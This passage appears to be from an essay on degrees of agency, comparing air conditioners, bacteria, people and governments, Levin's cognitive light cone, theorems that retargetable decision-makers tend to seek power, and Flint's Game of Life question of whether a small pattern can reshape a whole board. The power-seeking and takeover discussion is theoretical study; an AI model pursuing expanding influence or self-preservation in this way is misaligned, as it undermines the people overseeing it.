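The proposals disagree about devices partly because they answer different questions.

| Demand | Question it answers | Ordinary air conditioner | Self-reversing air conditioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation (Kenton and colleagues) | Does it act because of what its actions bring about? | No | Yes, for swapped wires |
| Learning (Räz) | Did it acquire its own way of acting? | No | No |
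| Changing rules (Kagan and colleagues) | Does it process information in a way that agency requires? | No | Depends on the description |
| Functional agency (Miehling and colleagues) | Can it pursue a given goal when its actions have new effects? | No | Barely |
| Its own norms (Barandiaran and colleagues) | Does it act on its own behalf? | No | No |
| Influence | How much of the future depends on it? | Very little | Very little |

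Someone who cares only about how much of the future depends on a thing could drop every requirement for agency except influence. For example, a tiny machine that turns rock into copies of itself by a fixed rule might cover every continent with them within a century. It would never learn, would have no model of anything, and would carry on in the same way whatever its copies did to the planet. The machine would be only in Class II, but it would matter enormously whatever its inner organisation. Flint's definition would count the planet and the machines together as an optimizing system, although, as Kenton and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify which part of such a system is the agent.

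The bacteria that oxygenated the atmosphere would presumably have kept photosynthesising even if the oxygen had never built up, so they didn't produce it in order to change the air. Much of the human influence on the climate was also a side effect. People burned coal for heat and power, and would have done so even if carbon dioxide had no effect on temperature. A definition of agency that counted only directed influence would leave out some of the largest changes that living things have made to the Earth.

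Influence doesn't require adaptation, even on a planetary scale, but adaptation helps explain why some influence lasts. To stop the rock-eating machine, people would need to find one condition that its rule can't handle and make that condition permanent. An opponent that adapts would look for a way around it. Over the next fifty years, new materials, laws and weather will change the effects of almost every action in a district. The people who live there can change what they do in response, but an air conditioner's rule will work only while the world stays roughly as its designer expected.

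## How far, how long and towards how many goals

An air conditioner that adapted perfectly would still affect only one room. Four other features help explain why a district's future depends much more on its people than on its appliances. People can steer things that are far away or far in the future. They can do so under a wide range of conditions and towards very different goals. They can also use the influence they have to gain more.

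### Ten hours after the air conditioner stops

Suppose it is always 28 degrees outside, and an air conditioner has been keeping a room at 22. If someone switches it off, the room warms up, and the 6-degree difference that the machine made shrinks:

difference after t hours = 6 × e^(−t/2) degrees.

The 2 in the exponent is the room's time constant, the number of hours the difference takes to fall to about 37 percent of its size. The difference is about half a degree after five hours and about 0.04 degrees after ten, too little for anyone to notice. In a room with thick stone walls and a time constant of 20 hours, it would still be 3.6 degrees after ten hours, so the duration depends on the building as well as the machine.

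The air conditioner also has effects that last much longer. If a power station burned gas to run it, part of the carbon dioxide will still be in the air in several centuries. But the air conditioner doesn't steer the climate. If someone removed the carbon dioxide from the air, the machine would do nothing to replace it, and it would run just as much if the carbon dioxide did twice the harm. We therefore have to distinguish how far a system's effects spread from its *reach*, the distance in space and time over which it can steer. The air conditioner's effects spread around the world and last for centuries, but its reach is one room for a few hours.

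A good air conditioner can keep a room at 22 degrees for fifteen years, but it does this by repeating an action whose effect soon fades. Its owner can order insulation today to help keep the room cool next summer, or plant a tree that will shade the window in twenty years.

Steering events over decades is difficult because disturbances accumulate. People deal with this partly by making things that last, such as dams, and partly by arranging for somebody to correct what goes wrong. A woman who leaves her garden to a trust can't replace a tree that dies in a drought after her death, but the trustees can.

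### The cognitive light cone

The biologist Michael Levin compares living things and machines by the size of their goals. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, Levin (2019) defines a *cognitive light cone* as the boundary around the most distant events, in space and time, that a system can measure and tries to regulate. The term comes from relativity, where an event's light cone contains everything that the event could affect or that could have affected it, because nothing travels faster than light. A tick's cognitive light cone is tiny, because the tick has little memory and responds only to what is right next to it. A dog remembers a lot, but nobody can get it to care about what will happen in two weeks or several miles away. Humans plan decades ahead, and some worry about the eventual fate of the sun.

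In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) explains that the cone represents the scale of a system's goals, not the range of its senses or limbs. An astronomer who looks at another galaxy therefore doesn't have a larger cone than a gardener, unless the astronomer also wants to change something there.

Levin's account of cancer shows that something with small goals can have large effects. The cells of a healthy body exchange electrical signals and together maintain organs for decades, longer than many of the cells live. On his account, a cancer cell is cut off from these signals and goes back to pursuing only its own growth, treating the rest of the body as its surroundings. Its cone shrinks to the size of one cell, yet it may kill the whole body, and itself, within a year. Levin reports that in tadpoles with normal genes, changing the electrical state of one group of cells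 was enough to make pigment cells spread like a cancer. This result supports the claim that communication between cells matters, but one could accept that claim without describing cells as having goals.

Cones are difficult to measure, and Levin calls his own diagrams only semi-quantitative. *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences* measures one in simulated embryos by finding the farthest distance a cell can use as a setpoint for its next action. This distance grew at first when cells could share their stress, which is a signal of how far they are from their goals. Nobody has a comparable measurement for a person or a government.

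A large cone doesn't guarantee much influence, either, because reach requires both a distant goal and some means that work at that distance. *Bioelectric networks* points out that humans can pursue planet-scale goals that may be completed only long after their deaths. But a man who writes to every head of state each week to demand world peace may have no effect at all, despite his enormous cone.

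The scale of a system's goals matters more when we ask whether it will try to gain influence. Even if power is useful for most goals, an agent has a reason to seek wide influence only if its goals are large enough to benefit from it. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to be more certain that at least one arrives, but hardly anyone thinks about coffee that way. An agent that wanted to make the arrival of one coffee as certain as possible, whatever that took, would have a goal that sounds small but has no limit in practice.

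Wide influence can come from small goals. Humans took over most of the planet without anyone having a centuries-long plan to do so. Many people each invented a slightly better tool or settled slightly further away, and the effects added up.

### Conditions and targets

Steering also has to work when conditions change. A robot can get a ball to the bottom of a bowl despite barriers, but *The ground of optimization* points out that the robot also adds new ways for the system to fail. Changing a single bit in its memory might disable it or make it push the ball uphill. Flint describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth leaving its basin of attraction. Even though human bodies are less sturdy than most metal boxes, people can cope with a much wider range of conditions than an appliance can, and have lived in the Arctic and in deserts for thousands of years.

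It is also easy to give people new targets. Levin places systems on an "axis of persuadability" according to what it takes to change their behaviour. Changing what a mechanical clock does means rebuilding part of the mechanism. A thermostat only needs a new setting, and the user doesn't have to know how it will reach the new temperature. A trainer can use rewards to teach a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts without knowing anything about its neurons. A good argument may be enough to change what a human does.

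An air conditioner is also easy to retarget, since anyone can press a button, but its targets lack variety. If its settings run from 16 to 30 degrees in half-degree steps, it has 29 targets, all temperatures, while a vacuum that can clean any selection of five rooms has 31, all clean floors. A builder can stop work on a hospital and start on a flood barrier after one telephone call. MacDermott and colleagues capture this variety by asking which changes to its goal an agent can adapt to. They call this retargetability or task generality.

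Flexibility about goals becomes more important the further ahead one looks, because a system with a fixed target will probably end up pursuing something that no longer matters.

### Gaining further means

Retargetability is also connected to seeking power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) studies procedures whose choices depend on a parameter, such as a supplied goal. One example takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Changing the number from 1 to any other changes the choice from A to B, so the procedure is retargetable, and it chooses B for five of the six numbers. A procedure that always chooses A is not retargetable.

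Retargetable procedures choose from the larger set of outcomes under most settings, so they tend to keep their options open, as optimal agents do in the theorems about POWER. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends this result to a range of other decision-makers, including ones that learn from their environment, and argues that retargetability is sufficient for a tendency to seek power.

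The result still counts settings without showing which ones people will choose, so Thorstad's objection to reshuffling an agent's goals applies here too. The result also requires the larger set of outcomes to be available to the agent. An air conditioner is retargetable, but none of its 29 settings makes it acquire a second compressor, because it has no action that would get one.

People can act to gain further means. A woman who wants to protect her street from floods can save money, study engineering, start a company or persuade her neighbours to help. A robot vacuum can recharge itself, but it can't buy another vacuum. A bacterium can copy itself, but apart from the occasional mutation, each copy can do only what the original could. The new kinds of means that people gain improve the other three features. A telephone extends a person's reach, a generator lets them keep working during a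 power cut, and a training course lets them pursue new goals. So the ability to gain further means is probably the most important of the four features for influence over fifty years.

### What researchers have listed

Several groups have listed what makes a system more of an agent. MacDermott and colleagues discuss eight dimensions: degrees of freedom, influence, coherence (how similar the goals behind different decisions are), self-preservation, and the speed, effectiveness, robustness and retargetability of adaptation. They would also add how clearly a boundary such as a skin or cell wall separates the agent from its surroundings, and how much the agent perceives.

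Governments are an example of coherence because they can pursue large infrastructure projects for decades, whereas the language-model agents of 2023, such as AutoGPT, quickly went off course. Self-preservation supports coherence because an agent that stops existing can't finish anything. But a system such as GPS navigation can be somewhat goal-directed without it.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, are more concerned with what could go wrong when people hand over tasks to software. They identify four characteristics:

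- *underspecification*, which is how far a system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it;
- *directness of impact*, which is how far it affects the world without a human stepping in;
- *goal-directedness*, which is how far it acts as if designed or trained to achieve a measurable objective;
- *long-term planning*, which is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long period.

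A search engine leaves its user to choose the queries, read the papers and write the literature review. A system that does all of this when given only a topic has more agency. Chan and colleagues intend their list only for algorithmic systems, and it would give odd results for people. For example, a head of state rarely has a direct impact because she does almost everything through other people, but working through them is how she gets so much done.

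*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) characterises AI agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) summarises efficacy as the ability to interact directly with the environment, and generality as the ability to work across different roles and tasks. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) collects attributes from 21 scholarly works and singles out "temporal coherence", a recently coined term that it links to memory.

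The lists overlap a good deal. Long-term planning and goal complexity both relate to how far into the future a system's influence reaches, and generality is close to the variety of targets. But MacDermott and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel all omit gaining further means as a separate item. That omission may not matter much for describing what a system can do today, but it does for predicting its influence over decades.

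### The cases compared

The table rates five of the test cases on the four features and on coherence. The ratings are rough judgments, each with a reason.

| Case | Reach of steering | Range of conditions | Retargetability | Gaining further means | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioner | Very short: one room for a few hours | Narrow: it needs power and intact circuits | Easy, with little variety: a button changes the temperature | None: it can't acquire or build anything | High: every signal serves one temperature |
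| Robot vacuum | Short: one floor until dust returns | Narrow: it can get around a chair but not up the stairs | Easy, with little variety: its owner chooses the rooms | Almost none: it can recharge | High: nearly every move serves a clean floor |
| Bacterium | Very short: it follows chemicals right around it | Moderate: it repairs itself and finds food in varied surroundings | Hard: a new target usually takes a genetic change | Limited: it multiplies, but its copies have the same abilities | High: most of its behaviour serves survival and growth |
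| Human | Long: people plan decades ahead and act at a distance | Wide: people learn, use tools and help each other | Easy, with great variety: a conversation can be enough | High: people earn, learn, invent and persuade | Mixed: a person's goals conflict and change |
| Government | Very long: its projects can outlast the officials who began them | Wide: it can replace its members, but fails if people stop obeying | Slow, with great variety: new goals often need laws or elections | Very high: it can tax, borrow and grant itself powers | Mixed: departments and successive leaders disagree |

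A government generally has a longer reach than a person but is harder to retarget, and the two properties are connected. If every conversation could change a government's plans, it would never finish a railway. A person who can be talked into anything also struggles to finish long projects. Being easier to retarget therefore doesn't always give an agent more influence.

### Degree or kind

Levin thinks it is hopeless to look for a sharp line between true cognition and mere physics. Engineers could in principle combine living brain cells and robotics in any proportion, from 5 percent living cells to 95 percent, and nobody has proposed a convincing percentage at which the result becomes an agent. This is a good argument against a sharp line, but it doesn't show that the two ends are alike. Levin himself speaks of great transitions, including the ability to work towards something that will outlast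 one's own life.

When a system can gain further means, a small difference in degree can also lead to very different results. Suppose we could measure a system's means as a single quantity, such as money. If it loses 1 percent of them every month, it has about 0.2 percent left after fifty years. If it gains 1 percent every month, it has almost 400 times what it started with. The monthly rates differ by only 2 percentage points, but over fifty years one system all but disappears and the other becomes one of the main things that the district's future depends on. No real system grows at a constant rate for that long, and most people never come close. Still, a person's means can grow, while an appliance's can't without someone else's help.

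### Why one number won't do

MacDermott and colleagues rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, but find other comparisons less simple. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is more coherent than any human, since all its moves serve the goal of winning. But it has far fewer degrees of freedom, because it can only choose moves on a board with 361 points.

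This suggests a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Under this ordering, neither AlphaGo nor a human ranks above the other. But a person doesn't rank above an air conditioner either, because the air conditioner is more coherent. To put the person above the air conditioner, which is the obvious ranking, we have to weight the dimensions so that the person's enormous advantages outweigh this small disadvantage.

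Which system scores higher can depend on the weights. Suppose AlphaGo scores 0.9 for coherence and 0.1 for freedom, and a human scores 0.5 and 0.9. If coherence has weight w and freedom has weight 1 − w, AlphaGo's total is 0.1 + 0.8w and the human's is 0.9 − 0.4w, so AlphaGo scores higher if w is above 2/3. We can't work out the correct weight from facts about AlphaGo or humans, and the scores depend on how one scales each dimension. Levin likewise denies that cognition is a single parameter, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each system a profile on their four dimensions.

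We can still get a single number by asking a narrower question, such as how much a system could change the probability that a particular district floods in the next fifty years. The dimensions help explain that number but don't have to add up to it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an agent's influence, adaptation and coherence might each set an upper limit on its overall goal-directedness or optimization power, although they leave this question for future work. Upper limits seem a better model than a weighted sum, because excellence on one dimension often can't make up for a severe limit on another. A perfectly coherent AlphaGo, for example, could still only place stones on a board.

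## Whether a small pattern can determine a large region

Humans started out in one part of Africa and now affect every continent. In 2021 Flint suggested that this capacity to start small and later shape a much larger region may be what matters most about agents. He also thinks that whether anything can have this capacity is a basic fact about a world's physics. He posed the question for Conway's Game of Life because its rules are simple and because people aren't used to seeing anything there that gathers resources and acts.

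In Conway's Game of Life, a live cell survives with two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life with exactly three. Enthusiasts have built logic gates and complete computers from patterns that follow these rules, and in principle such a computer can calculate anything an ordinary one can.

Flint's *control question* concerns a board of 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ cells. A designer chooses the starting state of every cell in a 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ square in one corner. A coin toss sets each of the other cells, and the designer doesn't see the results before choosing. Can the designer set up the corner so that after 10⁶⁰ steps the whole board resembles a giant smiley face?

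The corner makes up only one part in 10²⁰ of the board, but its effects have plenty of time to spread. Nothing in Life spreads faster than one cell per step, so an effect of the corner could reach the far side in about 10³⁰ steps. Even a front that advanced one cell every 10²⁹ steps would cross the board before the deadline. But a single machine that worked through the cells one at a time would have only one step for each, so it would need to build helpers or copies of itself.

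The main difficulty is that patterns in Life are fragile. One stray live cell can change how a whole pattern develops, and flipping almost any cell of a Life computer stops it from working. The pattern in the corner must influence the whole board and bring it close to one picture from nearly every starting state. Flint is asking, in the terms of his earlier work, whether the right corner pattern can make the whole board an optimizing system.

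### Repairing the question

No pattern in the corner can produce the smiley face for every result of the coin tosses. Richard Kennaway, one of Flint's readers, gave a simple proof. Suppose the tosses leave the rest of the board empty, except that the opposite corner contains the designer's own pattern turned through 180 degrees. The board then looks the same after half a turn, and because Life's rules are the same in all directions, this remains true at every later step. A smiley face doesn't look the same after half a turn, so the corner fails whatever pattern the designer chose. Charlie Steiner, another reader, raised the more general problem that the random region might contain a rival pattern that produces a frowning face, in which case at least one of the two patterns has to fail.

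Flint therefore asks for success on most random starts, not all. He sets the threshold at 99 percent in one place and 1 percent in another. The higher figure seems better, since a corner that failed 99 times out of 100 would hardly determine what happened to the board. The lower figure would make sense if rivals were common, but coin tosses almost never produce one. Any particular pattern of 10⁴⁰ cells has a 1 in 2^(10⁴⁰) chance of appearing at a given place, and the board has fewer than 10⁶⁰ places for it.

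The target also has to be simple. There are 2^(10⁴⁰) ways to set the corner and 2^(10⁶⁰) states of the whole board. Life is deterministic, so for any result of the coin tosses, each setting of the corner leads to exactly one final state. The designer can therefore choose among at most 2^(10⁴⁰) final states, so almost every state is out of reach. The corner's empowerment over the final board is at most 10⁴⁰ bits, whereas a free choice among all states would take 10⁶⁰ bits. Some states are also unreachable because no earlier state leads to them.

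Flint solves this by requiring only a close resemblance to the target, and by choosing a target with low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can describe it. The low complexity matters more than the tolerance for error. Suppose the designer may get 1 percent of the cells wrong. Each final state is then close enough to about 2^(0.08 × 10⁶⁰) targets, but even 2^(10⁴⁰) such states cover almost none of the 2^(10⁶⁰) possible targets. Most targets are random-looking arrangements that the corner is too small to store. It can store a smiley face, because a formula for a circle, two eyes and a mouth takes up very little space and works on a board of any size.

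The rules forbid some details of a picture, and allowing some errors deals with this. For example, a solid patch of live cells can't last, because every interior cell has eight live neighbours and dies at the next step. The face would have to consist of small stable objects with gaps between them, like a picture printed in dots.

Even a small, stable target can be impossible to construct. *29-year-old Conway conjecture settled* describes a stable object with 306 live cells that no collision of gliders can produce, and according to *Unique father problem*, an enthusiast had found one with only 154 by April 2025. Each contains a patch that can exist at one step only if it already existed at the step before, so no machine can build it. This doesn't matter for the smiley face, which could be made from blocks of four cells instead.

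### Influence instead of intelligence

One way to answer the control question would be to build an AI in the corner, a pattern that senses its surroundings, forms hypotheses about them and acts to produce the face. Flint goes further and proposes the *AI hypothesis*, that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than the one it started in does so through perception, cognition and action that we would recognise as an AI's.

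If this is true, Flint suggests, we could define an AI as a pattern that starts out small but whose initial arrangement significantly influences the eventual shape of a much larger region. People usually measure intelligence by comparing the observations a system receives with its actions, but a pattern spreading across a Life board may have no fixed boundary where we could count either. We can still ask how the final board would differ if the corner had started differently, although Flint admits that it may be hard to predict which patterns will have a large influence.

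If we define "AI" as whatever has this kind of influence, the hypothesis is true by definition and we learn nothing about cognition from it. Testing the hypothesis requires a separate account of perception and cognition, based on, for example, learning or having a model of outcomes, and Flint doesn't give one. He considered writing "life-like" instead of "AI-like" but recognised that this might be too vague or circular.

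The definition also counts only the influence a pattern actually has. A brilliant pattern that could have taken over the board but stayed in its corner and played chess against itself would not count as an AI. One of Flint's readers makes this point about a very clever machine that doesn't want to affect the future much. Changing "influences" to "could influence" would make the definition include such a machine.

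A supernova is also a problem for the definition, because a star is tiny compared with the region its explosion affects. Flint excludes it by requiring that a pattern be able to arrange matter and energy into any shape that has a short description. A natural test is to change the pattern slightly at the start. If the corner contains a working face-builder, replacing its stored formula would produce a square, a spiral or a letter. No small change to a star would make its remains form a letter. This test of retargetability, with shapes as the targets, is stricter than requiring a small target, because it would exclude the star even if every explosion left exactly the same arrangement behind.

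### Trees, bacteria and rovers

Trees and bacteria also started out small and have reshaped the Earth. One critic asked Flint whether they have the perception, cognition and action of an AI. Flint accepts the examples and sees no fundamental difference, as far as reshaping the world goes, between trees, bacteria, humans and hypothetical future AIs. He thinks the distance between planets and the presence of more powerful things, such as humans, limit trees and bacteria. He thinks all of these differ fundamentally from rocks, armchairs, microwave ovens, the Mars rover *Opportunity* and Waymo's self-driving cars as of 2021, none of which starts small and eventually reshapes a large region.

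The critic replied that only some of the things on Flint's first list are intelligent, so using "AI" for what they have in common would cause confusion. Flint answered that if he built a robot that gathered resources and reproduced as well as a bacterium, any mainstream robotics conference would let him call it an AI, even if it did nothing else useful. He is probably right, but that doesn't show that the robot would have anything like cognition.

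A more serious problem is that Flint's requirement for excluding the supernova also excludes bacteria. Bacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, but they couldn't have drawn a smiley face with it. The requirement also excludes a machine that covers the continents with copies of itself by a fixed rule. Flint could drop the requirement and exclude the supernova in another way, for example by pointing out that an explosion fades while each new bacterium can go on to multiply. Or he could keep it and accept that bacteria have only part of what he is looking for. The second option seems better, because growing in influence and being able to choose what to do with it are separate abilities. Bacteria have the first, a person with a pencil has the second on a small scale, and humanity has a good deal of both.

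### Whether it takes a mind

Perhaps a machine with no cognition could draw the face. A Life enthusiast known as itaibn argues that the random region would soon look statistically the same everywhere, so a method that clears one part of it should work in every part. Inventing the method may take great intelligence, but the designer could then build it into the corner, so nothing on the board would need to be intelligent.

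Suppose a machine clears the patch next to it, builds a copy of itself there and gives the copy the copy's coordinates. These are two numbers of up to 10³⁰, which take about 200 bits to store. Each copy uses the formula for the face to calculate whether its patch should be dark, and at a set time it replaces itself with blocks or with nothing. The machine needs some way to detect whether a patch is clear, but it doesn't learn or form hypotheses. Another reader described a more elaborate plan, in which protective walls have sensors and a fixed response to each common kind of debris, and compared it to the simple programmed opponents in video games.

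Flint replied to itaibn that matter is also spread roughly evenly through our universe, but a small device that eventually rearranged the cosmos into a chosen pattern would seem to need something like an AI. If an unintelligent pattern can do this in Life, he wants to know what makes our physics different. If unintelligent machines could do it in our universe too, he would rather study them than AI, because he cares about intelligence only for its ability to influence the future in a directed way.

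This reply weakens the AI hypothesis more than it seems to. Flint stated the hypothesis for any pattern of physics, so a single mindless face-builder in Life would refute it. That would leave only a conjecture about our own universe, which is still plausible, at least for the Earth, where a machine would meet oceans, cities and people who want to stop it, instead of the same kind of debris everywhere.

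The critic who mentioned trees and bacteria also argued that randomness makes it just as hard to keep an AI running as to draw the face. Anyone who could build a computer sturdy enough to run an AI on a random board could probably build something much simpler that draws the face. Flint answered that an AI in Life is hard to build because the software is hard to write. But that difficulty adds to the advantage of the simpler machine, because an AI would need both the software and a sturdy computer to run it on.

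Another objection is that the designer can do all the learning in advance, because Life's rules are simple and known, and so is the probability of each random start. On this view, an AI is something that could produce the face even when it has to discover the rules or find patterns in its surroundings. To test for that ability, we could replace the coin tosses with a Solomonoff prior, which makes a starting state more likely if a shorter program can generate it. The region might then contain stripes, a repeating code or a large hostile machine, and the designer wouldn't know which to prepare for.

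This change would make the AI hypothesis much more plausible, for the same reason that a program needs to learn if it has to find its way around 2⁵² possible grids. But the need for intelligence would then depend on how unfamiliar the region is and have little to do with its size. For example, an explorer in a small unfamiliar cave may need more intelligence than a machine that tiles an endless empty plain.

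Flint and itaibn also disagreed about contests between patterns. According to itaibn, the winner could be less intelligent than its rivals if its designer had built in the solutions to difficult military problems. Flint asked on what basis anyone could call a pattern more intelligent than one that reliably beat it. One basis is how well each would do if the contest changed. A chess program that has memorised winning lines might beat a better player every time until someone moved a pawn in the starting position. Measuring influence under a single set of conditions doesn't show how well a pattern would do under others.

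### Clearing the debris

Much of this argument depends on whether any machine in Life, intelligent or not, could clear a path through the random region. The region soon settles into what enthusiasts call *ash*, scattered small objects that never change or that repeat a short cycle. In *Ash*, Shintyakov (2008) reports that about 2.8 percent of the cells end up live, almost regardless of how many were live at the start. Describing cells at that density takes at most 0.18 bits per cell, compared with 1 bit per cell for the coin tosses, so the region loses more than 80 percent of its uncertainty without any machine acting on it.

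We can estimate which patterns the coin tosses will produce somewhere on the board. A given pattern of n cells has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of appearing at any given place, so a board of A cells should contain about

A × 2⁻ⁿ

copies of it. With 10⁶⁰ cells, this gives about ten copies of any 14-by-14 pattern, while a particular 15-by-15 pattern has only about a one in 50 million chance of appearing at all. In the discussion of Flint's question, a reader put the limit at about 20 by 20 cells, but that calculation assumes a board of 10¹²⁰ cells. If the smallest intelligent pattern needed a billion cells, the board would need about 2^(1,000,000,000) cells before one was likely to appear by chance.

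The estimate applies to the random start, not the ash, because the surrounding chaos will destroy most small patterns. Some awkward objects will survive, however, and a machine that has to clear 10⁶⁰ cells will encounter even very rare ones.

Enthusiasts can already build extremely complex patterns on an empty board. *New Technology from the Replicator Project (2013)* reports a working replicator, although each parent could make only one child, because the child then blocked it from making more. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* describes a method that needs only a few gliders, with the whole blueprint encoded in the distances between them. The method takes up a lot of space, because every extra bit of blueprint doubles the range of distances required.

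Surviving among debris is much harder. *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI* points out that even eaters, which absorb gliders, work only when the gliders come from particular directions. It suggests that on a very sparse board, a clever agent could send out gliders to find debris, remove it and stop incoming projectiles. On a half-full board, the agent would need to start with a large safe space around it. Flint's designer can leave such a space inside the corner, but gliders from the chaos outside would still fly into it.

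Dave Greene, another Life enthusiast, replied to Shintyakov in January 2009 that he thought a reliable ash cleaner was very unlikely to exist, but he sketched a possible design. A machine behind a shield of blocks would test the nearby cells one at a time, using a reaction that destroys the most common objects and sends back a signal if the cell was empty. If the signal didn't return, the machine would start again from the first cell. The difficult part is finding the reaction, because it has to work on each kind of object in every orientation, without information about which one is there.

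The forum discussion *Life inside the game of life* describes early experiments by itaibn, who fired gliders into settled ash. Firing one every 200 or 1,000 steps cut narrow trails, some of them 10,000 cells long. At the shorter interval, extending a trail by one cell took about 20 gliders, or 4,000 steps. A trail that kept up this pace would cross Flint's board in about 4 × 10³³ steps, a tiny fraction of the time available. Intervals of 30 and 100 steps didn't seem to work, and neither did odd intervals. The results were informal, with no statistical tests, and a trail could grow or shrink by hundreds of cells by chance.

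Some objects in the ash absorb gliders without being damaged, and a single one can block a trail permanently. The trails were also too narrow to build in. In January 2015 itaibn reported that further experiments had shown that switching back and forth between two neighbouring lanes did not widen the trails, though it had seemed to at first.

A cleaner doesn't have to be perfect. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the number of replicators will still grow on average if they fail less than half the time. Suppose that each attempt has a 60 percent chance of producing a second machine and a 40 percent chance of destroying the first. If q is the probability that one machine's descendants eventually die out, then

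q = 0.4 + 0.6q²,

which gives q = 2/3. If the corner starts with twelve machines, all twelve lines die out with a probability of (2/3)¹², or less than 1 percent. This assumes that failures are independent and that there is always room for another copy. The survivors would also have to clear enough of the board for the face to be recognisable. Still, the calculation shows that very unreliable machines might together meet Flint's 99 percent threshold.

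Around the time of Flint's question, one enthusiast fired gliders slowly along twenty adjacent lanes to try to cut a wide path. The collisions created more ash than they destroyed, and a column of ash grew back towards the source of the gliders. But by October 2021, Greene wrote that the technology for clearing ash, though not entirely proven, looked a lot more likely than it had a year earlier. He didn't expect it to be foolproof, but thought it might be reliable enough for a very slow face-builder to succeed more than 99 percent of the time.

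Enthusiasts were still working on the problem in the summer of 2026. According to a post in *Construction Challenges and Ideas*, a user called PK22 found a new reaction while looking for groups of spaceships (patterns that travel across the board) that could clear ash. The reaction only lets a block absorb two spaceships. So there is reason to think that a mindless face-builder is possible, but there is not yet a working example, which would refute the AI hypothesis.

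### Physical universality

One of Flint's readers referred him to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's discussion of a related, precise question, which Janzing (2010) posed in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?* A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same local rule, as in Life. Janzing calls one *physically universal* if we can carry out any transformation of any finite region by setting the initial state of everything outside it and then letting the rule run.

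Part of the motivation for physical universality is that whatever controls a physical system is also a physical system, which may need its own controller, and so on. In a physically universal world, the same rule governs a system and its controller, so we can draw the boundary between them wherever we like.

*A Physically Universal Turing Machine (2020)* gives a compact definition. For every finite region D and every function g from the patterns on D to patterns on D, there must be a preparation y of everything outside D and a time t such that, for every pattern P on D,

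fᵗ(P ⊔ y) restricted to D = g(P).

Here, f is one step of the rule, and P ⊔ y is the board with P inside the region and y outside it. We have to choose y before we know P, so the same y has to work for every pattern the region might contain. *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton (2015)* describes this as building a machine that takes apart any pattern and replaces it with the chosen function of that pattern. Luke Schaeffer had already constructed a two-dimensional automaton in which this is possible. *Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles? (2017)* uses Schaeffer's version of the definition, which is equivalent to Janzing's and lets the result appear in a different region from the original pattern.

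| | Control question | Physical universality |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer prepares | One small corner | Everything outside a finite region |
| What the designer has to control | The whole board | The finite region |
| Contents the design must cope with | Nearly all | All |
| What the design must achieve | Roughly one simple picture | Any transformation, exactly |

A physically universal world can't contain anything indestructible, because for any object, some machine must be able to take it apart. One hope is that Life might allow a wall that nothing can break through from outside. Such a wall would protect the designer's corner, but if a small closed version of it appeared in the random region, no machine could ever clear it away.

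Life is not physically universal. *Simple negative result for physically universal controllers with macroscopic interface (2018)* credits Schaeffer with the observation that only a reversible automaton can be. In a reversible automaton, the present state always determines the previous one, whereas Life destroys information. Take a square of 5 by 5 live cells, and the same square with its centre cell dead. One step later the two patterns are identical, because the centre and the eight cells around it are dead in both cases, and the centre cell affects no others in that step. Nothing outside the square can ever respond to the difference, so no machine could turn one of these squares into a block and the other into empty space.

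The answer to the control question could still be yes. A rule that destroys information makes it easier for a machine to clear debris, because the machine doesn't have to preserve a record of what it clears. With a reversible rule on the same finite board, the answer would certainly be no. For any given corner, different coin tosses would have to lead to different final states. There are 2^(10⁶⁰ − 10⁴⁰) possible results of the tosses, but only about 2^(0.08 × 10⁶⁰) states that match the face in at least 99 percent of their cells. Almost every start would therefore have to end in a state that doesn't match the face that closely, however intelligent the pattern in the corner was.

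The fundamental laws of our physics are, as far as anyone knows, reversible in this sense. Builders on Earth get rid of disorder mostly as waste heat, which eventually escapes into cold space. If everything outside one small corner of the universe were completely random, there would be nowhere to put the disorder. Flint's board is therefore a poor model of our surroundings in this respect. Janzing uses a more realistic starting state to decide which configurations are physically likely. Because life needs a world that is out of equilibrium, half of the automaton is completely random and the other half is empty, like a hot reservoir next to a cold one. A version of the control question closer to our universe would also give the corner an empty region for the disorder it removes from the rest.

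## Whose influence it is

If a pattern in the corner of Flint's board ever drew the smiley face, one could credit either the pattern or the designer who put it there. Credit is just as hard to assign when a robot vacuum cleans a floor. The vacuum picked up the dirt, its owner bought it and set the timer, and its maker designed it to find its way around. If nobody in the household would have swept, the floor would have stayed dirty if any one of the three had been missing, so each seems to account for the whole change.

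Influence is easier to attribute when we ask about particular differences instead of the clean floor as a whole. The owner determined whether the floor was clean on Tuesday or only on Wednesday. The vacuum's map determined whether the kitchen came before the hall. The maker, by choosing the model's height, determined whether any vacuum of that model can get under a low sofa. This approach settles many disputes about credit, but not those in which several causes are necessary for exactly the same difference.

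### Two keys and one vault

Suppose a vault opens only if Anna and Ben both turn their keys, and they do. If we measure each person's share of the influence by what would be lost without them, Anna and Ben each get 100 percent, because the vault would have stayed shut if either key had not been turned. Their shares add up to 200 percent. If one key were enough and both turned theirs, removing one person would change nothing, so each would get zero, even though the vault would have stayed shut if neither had turned a key.

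One way to make the shares add up is to imagine the keys turning one after the other, credit the one that opens the vault, and average over the two possible orders. Anna and Ben then get half each. But they also get half each if either key is enough, so the shares don't show whether Anna can keep the vault shut on her own or Ben can open it without her. This may be a fair way to split a reward, but it poorly describes who controls the vault.

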